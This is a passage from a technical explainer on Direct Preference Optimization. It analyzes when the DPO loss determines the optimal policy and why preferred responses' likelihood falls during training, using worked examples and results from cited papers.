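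DPO avoids this error because its classifier takes the pair as given and predicts only the order. Suppose we sample one response from $\pi^*$ and one from the reference model. The probability of drawing B from $\pi^*$ and A from the reference is $0.545\times0.4=0.218$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.182\times0.3=0.055$. Given that the pair is A and B, B came from $\pi^*$ 80 percent of the time, which is also how often annotators prefer B to A.

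The agreement is exact only at $\beta=1$, because the log-odds are $(r_1-r_2)/\beta$ for the NCE task and $r_1-r_2$ for annotators. DPO's factor of $\beta$ is right for annotators. If the preferred responses were instead samples from $\pi^*$, the same loss would converge to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta^2)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this policy multiplies rewards by 100, whereas the optimal policy multiplies them by 10. NCE therefore explains the form of the DPO loss, but the scale comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

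The two settings also produce pairs at different rates. Pairs of A and B make up 27 percent of the total in the NCE task and 24 percent when the reference model generates both responses. These rates do not affect the optimum of a policy flexible enough to match the preference probability of every pair at once, but they do affect the optimum of a policy that cannot.

### What the policy's normalization rules out

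The second part of the check is whether we can add a nonzero constant $c(x)$ to the implicit rewards of all responses to $x$. This would not change the classifier's predictions, but no normalized policy can produce the shifted rewards. Any normalized policy satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)]=1$, so the equality holds at every step of training, whatever the data or the loss. A shift would multiply this average by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so $c(x)$ must be zero, in line with Ma and Collins's uniqueness condition for ranking NCE. The constant $C(x)$ in the InfoNCA theorem is arbitrary because the reward function there is unconstrained, but it must be $-\beta\log Z(x)$ when the reward is a log-ratio of two normalized models and the labels follow Bradley-Terry.

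Two averages follow directly from the definition of the implicit reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le0,\qquad\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\hat r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge0.$$

Once the policy differs from the reference model, the reference model's responses have a negative implicit reward on average. A negative value for a typical one is therefore not a sign of failure.

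Normalization prevents the log-densities of all responses from shifting by the same amount, but it barely limits a shift in just two of them. For example, if the reference model assigns log-densities of −50 and −52 to a pair of responses, their total probability is about $2\times10^{-22}$. Both could become a million times less likely, and all other responses together would gain only about $2\times10^{-22}$ in probability. Both log-densities could also rise by almost 49.9 before their probabilities summed to one.

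### When the comparisons determine the policy

Comparisons can supply what normalization leaves open. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that there are unlimited labels for each compared pair, and that the policy can represent any distribution. Suppose also that the comparisons link all the responses, so that we can get from any response to any other through a chain of compared pairs. Each compared pair then fixes one difference in implicit reward. Adding the differences along a chain fixes the difference between any two responses, and therefore the ratio of their probabilities. Only one set of probabilities has these ratios and sums to one, and $\pi^*$ satisfies both requirements. DPO therefore recovers $\pi^*$ exactly, with

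$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

Fisch and colleagues use the same argument for a related loss that fits reward differences by least squares. In their proof, they assume that the data include every possible pair, and they note that normalization then rules out an offset.

Under these conditions, DPO recovers the log-density of every response, including the additive constant, even though its loss depends only on differences between responses. Only the level of the true reward remains unknown.

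*Conditional equivalence* is a narrower matter than it sounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches reinforcement learning only if $\pi^*$ gives each preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Their starting point is the relation

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

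If the reference log-densities are −60 for the preferred response and −50 for the dispreferred one, a reward difference of 0.5 at $\beta=0.1$ closes only half the gap. The optimal policy still generates the dispreferred response about 150 times as often, so DPO can lower its loss without correcting the ranking.

However, the derivation of the DPO loss does not require the left-hand side to be positive. In this example the exact minimizer of DPO is still $\pi^*$, and reinforcement learning would produce the same ranking, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking is not necessarily a fault either. Every added token lowers a response's log-density, so a long preferred answer will often be less probable than a short bad one under any sensible model.

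Yang and colleagues also argue that weak gradients can keep a policy from reversing the ranking. The weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair, however biased the reference model is. In the example, the weight would still be 0.27 when the two responses became equally likely. Weak gradients are a serious problem only when $\beta$ times the initial gap is much larger than one.

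### Responses that nobody compared

Now suppose annotators compare only A and B, again preferring B 80 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\log4$, which means

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}=4\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}=4\times\frac{0.3}{0.4}=3.$$

Every policy of the form $(a,\,3a,\,1-4a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 0.25 meets this requirement. The table lists some of these policies and their values of $J$, the KL-penalized objective that DPO is meant to maximize.

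| Policy | $\pi(A)$ | $\pi(B)$ | $\pi(C)$ | $\hat r(B)$ | DPO loss | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.624 |
| $a=0.182$ (optimal) | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.598 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| $a=0.175$ | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.787 |
| $a=0.100$ | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| $a=0.050$ | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.800 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.186 |

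The last policy halves the probability of the preferred response and moves most of the probability to C, which no annotator saw. It fits the preference data perfectly but scores worse on the objective than the untrained model. The probabilities sum to one under all five policies, so we cannot use normalization to distinguish them.

The result depends instead on the training procedure. With one adjustable logit per response, plain gradient descent from the reference model would raise B's logit, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. It would end at the optimal policy, because C's reward happens to lie halfway between the other two. If people hated C, training would end at the same policy, since the data contain nothing about C.

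Comparing B with C makes the solution unique again. Annotators prefer B two times out of three, and the reference model gives B and C equal probabilities, so $\pi(B)$ must be twice $\pi(C)$. Then $3a=2(1-4a)$, which gives $a=2/11=0.182$. In general, $n$ responses to a prompt need at least $n-1$ such comparisons, each with enough labels to estimate its preference probability. No dataset can provide these comparisons for text. A language model learns about responses outside the data only through the weights they share with the compared responses.

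*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the general result in an appendix. If the data come from a policy that never produces certain responses, then even with infinite data, a model that follows $\pi^*$ on the covered responses and any other distribution on the rest, suitably normalized, still minimizes the DPO loss.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that a policy's implicit reward can be accurate on the training distribution while its KL-penalized objective is minus infinity, because the policy generates responses to which the reference model gives zero probability. The same problem affects IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the difference in log-ratios toward a fixed target. A softmax reference model gives every response some probability, so the penalty stays finite, but it can be large. With $\beta=0.1$, putting all the probability on a response with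 a reference log-density of −1,000 incurs a penalty of 100 units of reward. Reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to samples from the current policy, so the penalty reflects such a shift, whereas DPO evaluates the policy only on the responses in its dataset.

### One label for each pair

The calculations so far use exact preference probabilities such as 80 percent. Many datasets contain only one label for each pair, so the observed frequency of the preferred response is 100 percent. The Bradley-Terry model can match that only with an infinite reward difference.

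Fisch and colleagues analyze this case under three assumptions: each pair has one label, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference in implicit reward for pair $i$, the loss is the sum of $-\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$ over all pairs. Because the pairs share no responses, each $\Delta_i$ can grow without affecting the others, and each term approaches zero only as $\Delta_i$ goes to infinity. They conclude in their first proposition that, for any $\beta>0$, every minimizer makes the preferred response infinitely more likely than the dispreferred one, relative to the reference model.

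By the corollary, the total probability of the dispreferred responses must go to zero in these minimizers, and each preferred response must keep a probability above zero, though it can be very small. With a single label that favors B over A, the loss approaches zero for any policy that approaches $(0,\,b,\,1-b)$ with $b>0$. Setting $b=0.001$ makes B 300 times less likely than at the start and gives nearly all the probability to C, which never appeared in training.

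A larger $\beta$ does not prevent this. In the original objective $\beta$ controls the KL penalty, but the DPO loss has no separate penalty, and $\beta$ only multiplies the log-ratios. An infinite difference remains infinite when multiplied by any positive number. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, find that with one label per pair the minimizers do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

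The value of $\beta$ affects how far the policy has moved at a given loss. Reducing a pair's loss to 0.01 requires an implicit reward difference of about 4.6, so the log-ratios must differ by about 4.6 at $\beta=1$ and by about 46 at $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model if training stops early, but does not change where unlimited training would lead.

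Real language models violate the third assumption because they use the same weights for all responses. Fisch and colleagues think their setting is closer to practice than it looks, since models have billions of parameters and datasets have one or a few labels per pair. Even so, the corollary establishes only what the loss allows, not which minimizer gradient descent will approach or how quickly.

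Uncertain labels remove the infinite differences but leave the policy undetermined. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, consider a target probability of $1-\varepsilon$ that the preferred response wins. Matching it requires

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\eta\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\qquad\eta=\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

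This is one equation with two unknown probabilities. In their example, $\varepsilon=1/11$, $\beta=1$ and the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, so $\eta=20$. The pair (0.4, 0.02) satisfies the equation and raises both probabilities above their reference values. The pair (0.004, 0.0002) also satisfies it but lowers both. Because the two probabilities sum to at most one, the preferred response's probability can be at most 20/21, but both probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero.

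Asadi and colleagues call this underspecification the root cause of the fall in preferred responses' probability, and add a constraint on the two probabilities to prevent it. They are right that a pair on its own gives one equation for two unknowns. Normalization adds a second equation but also a third unknown, the total probability of all other responses. In the three-response example, comparing B with C supplies the missing equation. The pairwise loss can therefore determine every probability if the comparisons cover the responses. This also qualifies the hypothesis of Chen and colleagues, in the InfoNCA paper, that preferred responses lose probability because DPO adjusts only relative rewards. To address the loss of probability, they propose a companion loss, NCA, that scores responses separately.

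### A policy that cannot represent the reward

Full coverage and unlimited labels are still not enough if the policy is too limited to represent $\pi^*$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the best available approximation to the preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data:

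$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can represent, $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons, and the KL divergence is between the two preference probabilities. If $\mathcal R$ contains a reward with the right differences, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the solution depends on which pairs are compared.

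Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $(e^\theta,\,e^{-\theta},\,1)$. The policy can favor the first response over the third only by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the best response. Solving the minimization with $\beta=1$ gives the following results.

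| Training | $\theta$ | $\pi(y_1)$ | $\pi(y_2)$, the best | $\pi(y_3)$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ | 0.60 | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.296 | 0.87 |
| Maximizing the KL-penalized objective | −1.00 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.42 |

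In the third row, DPO halves the probability of the best response, raises that of the second best and lowers the average reward below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons of all pairs and exact minimization. Gopalan and colleagues use the example to show that coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. They also distinguish the example, where the policy reverses the order of the two best responses, from the usual form of likelihood displacement, where the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fall but the gap between them still widens in favor of the preferred one.

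The bottom row assumes that the true reward is known, but in practice reinforcement learning uses a fitted reward model, which may also be misspecified. The advantage of the two-stage method is that a separate reward network does not have to be a log-ratio of the policy, so limits on the policy do not distort the reward estimate.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each training response, and a penalty keeps these numbers close to directions that would not change the solution of the KL-penalized objective. In the example, the first two responses must receive the same addition. The loss can then match all three preference probabilities at $\theta=-0.5/\beta$, whatever the mix of comparisons. But the derivation relies on an approximation for large $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the formula gives $\theta=-0.5$, while the exact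 optimum is about −1.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4 percent of the difficult multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before preference training. After training on general chat preferences, it reached 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. After training on preferences made from MMLU-Pro questions, it reached 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gains over DPO are consistent with the theory but do not establish the cause, because the numbers AuxDPO adds could also compensate for errors in the labels.

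A large network can be constrained in other ways. Hu and colleagues count early stopping, weight decay and limited numerical precision as constraints on the policy, and prove that DPO and the KL-penalized objective can have different solutions under a constraint. They checked this on three responses with known preference probabilities by adding the same penalty, the sum of the squared probabilities, to both objectives. The two solutions agreed almost exactly without the penalty and moved further apart as it became stronger.

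When training on single labels without a constraint, the minimizers of the DPO loss ignore the reference model and may give the preferred responses almost no probability. Early stopping keeps the policy away from those minimizers, but it also removes the guarantee that DPO solves the reinforcement learning problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it. Hu and colleagues conclude that this derivation cannot fully explain DPO's good results in practice, which depend on how the loss behaves under the constraints of actual training.

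## Measuring a fall in preferred likelihood and finding its cause

The DPO loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward depend only on the margin between two implicit rewards, so we can't tell from them whether the preferred responses became more or less likely. To find out, we have to record the log-densities separately. Explaining a fall in likelihood takes a few further measurements.

### What to record during training

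The basic measurements are the log-densities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, each minus its value under the reference model, and the margin between them. These are worth recording for held-out pairs as well as training pairs, because a model can memorize its training pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measure likelihood displacement by comparing the log-density of the preferred responses before and after training, both on average and pair by pair. The share of pairs with a fall is worth reporting alongside the average, which a few very large falls can dominate.

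A useful baseline is the mean implicit reward of fresh samples from the reference model. The reference model does not change, so we can draw these samples once and rescore them throughout training. The bound discussed below applies only if the samples stay out of the training data and come from the model's full distribution (temperature 1, no truncation of unlikely tokens). A response's log-density is a sum over its tokens, so storing the change in each token's log-probability adds almost no overhead and shows where in the response the fall occurs.

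*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for the margin to grow: both log-densities rise, both fall, or the dispreferred one falls while the preferred one holds steady or rises. The reference samples help interpret a fall in both.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Reference samples | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or rising | Falling | Falling slightly | Training separates the pairs as intended |
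| Falling | Falling faster | Falling about as much as preferred | The policy has moved away from the reference model's usual text in general |
| Falling | Falling faster | Nearly steady | The loss of probability is specific to text like the training pairs |
| Rising | Rising more slowly | Either | Training reinforces what the two responses have in common |

Comparisons across the columns need responses of similar length, since longer responses add up more token changes.

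### How much of the fall is arithmetic

The mean implicit reward of reference samples is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. By Jensen's inequality it is never positive, so it falls below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to argue that likelihoods should decrease under DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before starting DPO. If that model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, those responses are in effect reference samples, and their mean implicit reward must also fall.

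Their experiment, which trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, is consistent with this. With the fine-tuning step, the implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred summaries both fell while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

However, the bound covers all reference samples, and the preferred responses are a selection from them at best. If $q$ is the distribution of preferred responses for a prompt, then

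$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The preferred responses gain log-density on average whenever training brings the policy closer to $q$ than the reference model was. Fine-tuning the reference model on preferred responses reduces its distance from $q$, which leaves little room for a gain but rules one out only if the distance falls to exactly zero. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) doubt that it reaches zero in practice, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In typical pipelines the reference model generates both responses of a pair, and even a model fine-tuned on the preferred ones need not match their distribution.

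When the reference model generates both responses, the average implicit reward over preferred and dispreferred responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on held-out pairs. The average for preferred responses is higher by half the mean margin, so it can be positive or negative. The earlier three-response example shows both cases. Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and rewards of 0, 1.386 and 0.693. The table gives the average change in log-density at the exact optimal policy for three values of $\beta$.

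| $\beta$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Reference samples | $\pi^*(B)$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.013 | −0.016 | −0.002 | 0.323 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.016 | −0.313 | −0.165 | 0.545 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | −4.94 | −7.90 | −6.42 | 0.999 | 1.39 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the log-density of preferred responses falls by 4.94 on average, a factor of about 140, even though the policy is exactly optimal and almost always gives the best answer. Responses A and C win some of their comparisons, so they count as preferred in the data, but the optimal policy gives them almost no probability. A fall in the average therefore does not prove that training has missed its target. Nor is a fall inevitable, since the preferred average rises at $\beta=10$.

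The arithmetic cannot show why the preferred likelihood fell in a real run, because the bound holds for every normalized policy. It doesn't determine how far the policy moves or which responses lose probability when it does.

### Why shared weights push the preferred response down

The equal-loss policies described earlier show that DPO permits a fall, but the same freedom permits a rise. With a separate logit for each response, plain gradient descent would in fact always choose the rise. A small step that moves the two logits apart by $c$ each changes the preferred log-density by

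$$c\,\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)>0.$$

In a language model, the two responses share their weights, and an update that lowers one also moves the other. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-densities with respect to the weights. Chen and colleagues derive the rates of change when training follows the gradient of a single pair in very small steps:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w)=d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,\qquad\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_l)=d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

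The numbers $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure how strongly the loss pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. In the left equation, the first term is the effect of pushing the preferred response up. The second is the effect of pushing the dispreferred response down, which counteracts the first when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they usually did in these experiments.

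In DPO, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are equal. Writing $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the preferred response then falls exactly when

$$\rho\,\|s_l\|>\|s_w\|.$$

Suppose the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-densities have lengths 1 and 2, respectively, and $\rho=0.6$. Their inner product is 1.2, so the preferred log-density changes at a rate proportional to $1-1.2=-0.2$ and the dispreferred one at a rate proportional to $1.2-4=-2.8$. Both fall, but the margin grows at a rate proportional to 2.6. If the gradients had equal lengths, the preferred log-density would rise for any $\rho$ below one.

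The condition for a joint rise is $\rho\,\|s_w\|>\|s_l\|$, which is the condition for a joint fall with the two responses swapped, so the equations alone do not favor either direction. A joint fall is more likely because dispreferred responses tend to have longer gradients. If a token has probability 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits has a length of about 0.014 for the likely token and about 1.4 for the alternative. Fine-tuning on preferred responses makes their tokens more probable, which shortens their gradients, while DPO makes the dispreferred tokens less probable, which lengthens theirs. A longer dispreferred response also sums more token gradients.

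For any ratio $d_w/d_l$, the equations give a range in which the preferred response doesn't fall and the dispreferred one doesn't rise:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

In the numerical example, this range runs from 1.2 to 3.33, and DPO's fixed ratio of 1 lies below it. Chen and colleagues tested the account by rescaling the two gradients during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the range, without changing the loss. In models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, the preferred log-density then held steady or rose more often, usually after a short initial phase. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation would be, but the equations describe only one pair at a time. In a real batch, the other pairs also change the same weights, and AdamW rescales the gradients again.

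Supervised training is one way to check the claim that the gradients overlap. When Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the preferred responses, the dispreferred responses also became more likely.

### Responses with similar representations

Razin and colleagues explain which pairs have a strong overlap. Their account begins with the last layer of the network. The logit of a token $z$ is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ of the token's output vector and the hidden state, the network's internal representation of the text so far. For two single-token responses in the same context, the difference in log-probability is $\langle W_{w}-W_{l},h\rangle$. A training step therefore moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

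$$\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

Tokens gain most when their output vectors point along the difference between the two output vectors. If the two vectors are similar, their difference may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token.

Suppose a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", and the relevant tokens differ mainly in one feature, the strength of a denial. "Yes" has the value −1, "No" has 1 and "Never" has 2. The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is −1, so training moves the hidden state away from denial. One unit step changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. If their probabilities were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a factor of 46 instead of 17, but the probability that "No" lost has gone to "Yes".

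Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-token answer, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's likelihood during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
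|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

These runs had one prompt and one-token responses, so a fall in preferred likelihood doesn't require long responses or a conflict between training examples. The researchers found similar results with base models without the initial fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning step in Rafailov and colleagues' argument is not a necessary cause.

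For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. The theory treats them as freely adjustable, a common simplification, and leads to a score for each pair. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and the dispreferred response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

Up to a positive factor, DPO lowers the preferred log-density at the rate $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$. This has the same form as CHES, with gradients in place of hidden states. CHES needs only one pass over the data before training starts.

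To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took subsets of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained three models on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the fall in preferred likelihood, in every model. Training on high-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on low-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. Hidden states of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product in current models (over 99 percent of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score.

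A small edit distance between the two responses, meaning that few tokens differ, did not predict the falls when Razin and colleagues repeated the ranking with it. The preferred log-density rose on average in almost every subset. The inner product of the two final hidden states failed in the same way. Overlap in wording is evidently a poor proxy for overlap in the network's representations. Pal and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, which is plausible when the responses share a long opening. The opening has the same probability in both responses and cancels from the margin, so the loss does not penalize a fall in its probability. The test doesn't rule out that edit distance matters in datasets of near-identical pairs, such as corrected arithmetic.

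### Pushing down what is already unlikely

Another explanation considers only the dispreferred response. Lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent on the logits reduces that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The logit of the most likely other token rises the most, so the remaining tokens can lose probability after normalization.

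| Token | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.7000 | +0.70 | +0.16 |
| Preferred elsewhere | 0.2000 | +0.20 | −0.34 |
| Other | 0.0999 | +0.10 | −0.44 |
| Dispreferred | 0.0001 | −1.00 | −1.54 |

The changes are rates per unit of step size. When training pushes down a token that the model would hardly ever have produced, the second most likely token loses more than twice what the most likely token gains. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses from other sources makes even the desired outputs less likely.

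When a preferred and a dispreferred token compete in the same context, DPO's upward push cancels the effect, as the calculation with separate logits showed. But two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, DPO pushes dispreferred tokens down in contexts where it pushes no preferred token up. These changes affect the preferred response through the shared weights.

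Later papers identify more specific causes of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on models that process images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well. Their loss is small, but the part of the gradient that pushes their likelihood down remains disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where downward updates make errors grow fastest.

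The condition $\rho\,\|s_l\|>\|s_w\|$ covers both these explanations and the one based on similarity, although they seem to contradict each other. The preferred likelihood can fall when the two responses are hard to tell apart, because similar representations raise $\rho$. It can also fall when the dispreferred response is easy to reject, since an improbable response has a large gradient $s_l$. DPO's weighting of pairs does not remove this second problem, because every pair starts with the same weight, even if its dispreferred response is already improbable.

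### A few tokens account for much of the fall

A fall of 20 in a response's log-density could mean that 200 tokens each lost 0.1 or that two tokens each lost 10. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured the change in each token's log-probability after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the lowest change in each response was most often near −10, which means the token became about 22,000 times less likely. They conclude that a small set of outlier tokens causes a significant part of the displacement.

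The size of a fall can be hard to interpret because one token that the policy now avoids makes the entire response improbable, even if the policy would continue normally after that token. Suppose the reference model opens many answers with "Certainly!" and training removes the habit. Every preferred response with that opening then loses a lot of log-likelihood, but the change doesn't matter to readers. The consequences are different if the token is the first word of a refusal. Per-token log-probabilities identify the token in both cases, but someone still has to read the text to judge whether the change matters.

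Im and colleagues suggest that the outliers arise because improbable tokens dominate the gradient, which fits the difference in gradient lengths described above. They also attribute displacement to a lack of normalization in the implicit reward. In their illustration, the likelihoods of two compared responses fall while that of the only other response stays the same. A softmax policy cannot do this, and the paper itself notes that the partition function of such a model is fixed. The measurement of outlier tokens doesn't depend on that explanation. (Their remedy is a penalty on changes in the pair's total probability.)

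### Settings in which the preferred likelihood rises

When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, the log-densities of preferred and dispreferred responses both fell on held-out data. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred log-density rose and the dispreferred one fell. They think the results differ because UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of unequal ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and because Mistral-7B has greater capacity. Both the model and the dataset changed between the runs, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

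In a smaller experiment, they varied only the number of prompts, training with the DPO variant IPO on an artificial task with short token sequences. With few prompts, the preferred responses became more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely. With many prompts, both became less likely, and responses outside the data became more likely. The same weights have to fit more examples when there are more prompts, and Razin and colleagues prove that additional training examples can lower a preferred response's log-density even if the preferences in those examples are unrelated to it.

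The choice of model and dataset does not determine whether the preferred likelihood falls, either. In Chen and colleagues' DPO run on Mistral-7B, the log-densities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Learning rate, length of training and the starting checkpoint can all change the outcome, which is a reason to measure each run instead of relying on a published curve for the same model.

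### When a fall is harmless and when it does damage

When preferred responses lose probability, other responses gain it, and the harm depends on which ones gain. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because other spellings of "yes" gained the probability. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell by less (0.84, compared with 0.96), but the result was much worse because "Yes" gained.

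Several results show models improving while preferred responses become less likely. In the AlpacaFarm experiment of Tajwar and colleagues, DPO lowered the log-density of the preferred responses, while fine-tuning on those responses raised it. DPO nevertheless improved the score from a separate reward model more than fine-tuning did. Im and colleagues compared models before and after DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4, and on average accuracy across seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

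| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | Average change on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 → 23.7 | −2.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 → 21.7 | −3.25 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 → 9.0 | −1.58 |

The judge rated all three models' answers as better, but the models lost some accuracy elsewhere. Llama's average combines a gain of 4.7 points on MMLU with losses of more than 9 points on each of two other tests. The comparison can't establish that displacement caused the losses, since DPO changes many things at once, but it does show that better chat answers don't guarantee that the lost probability moved to harmless responses.

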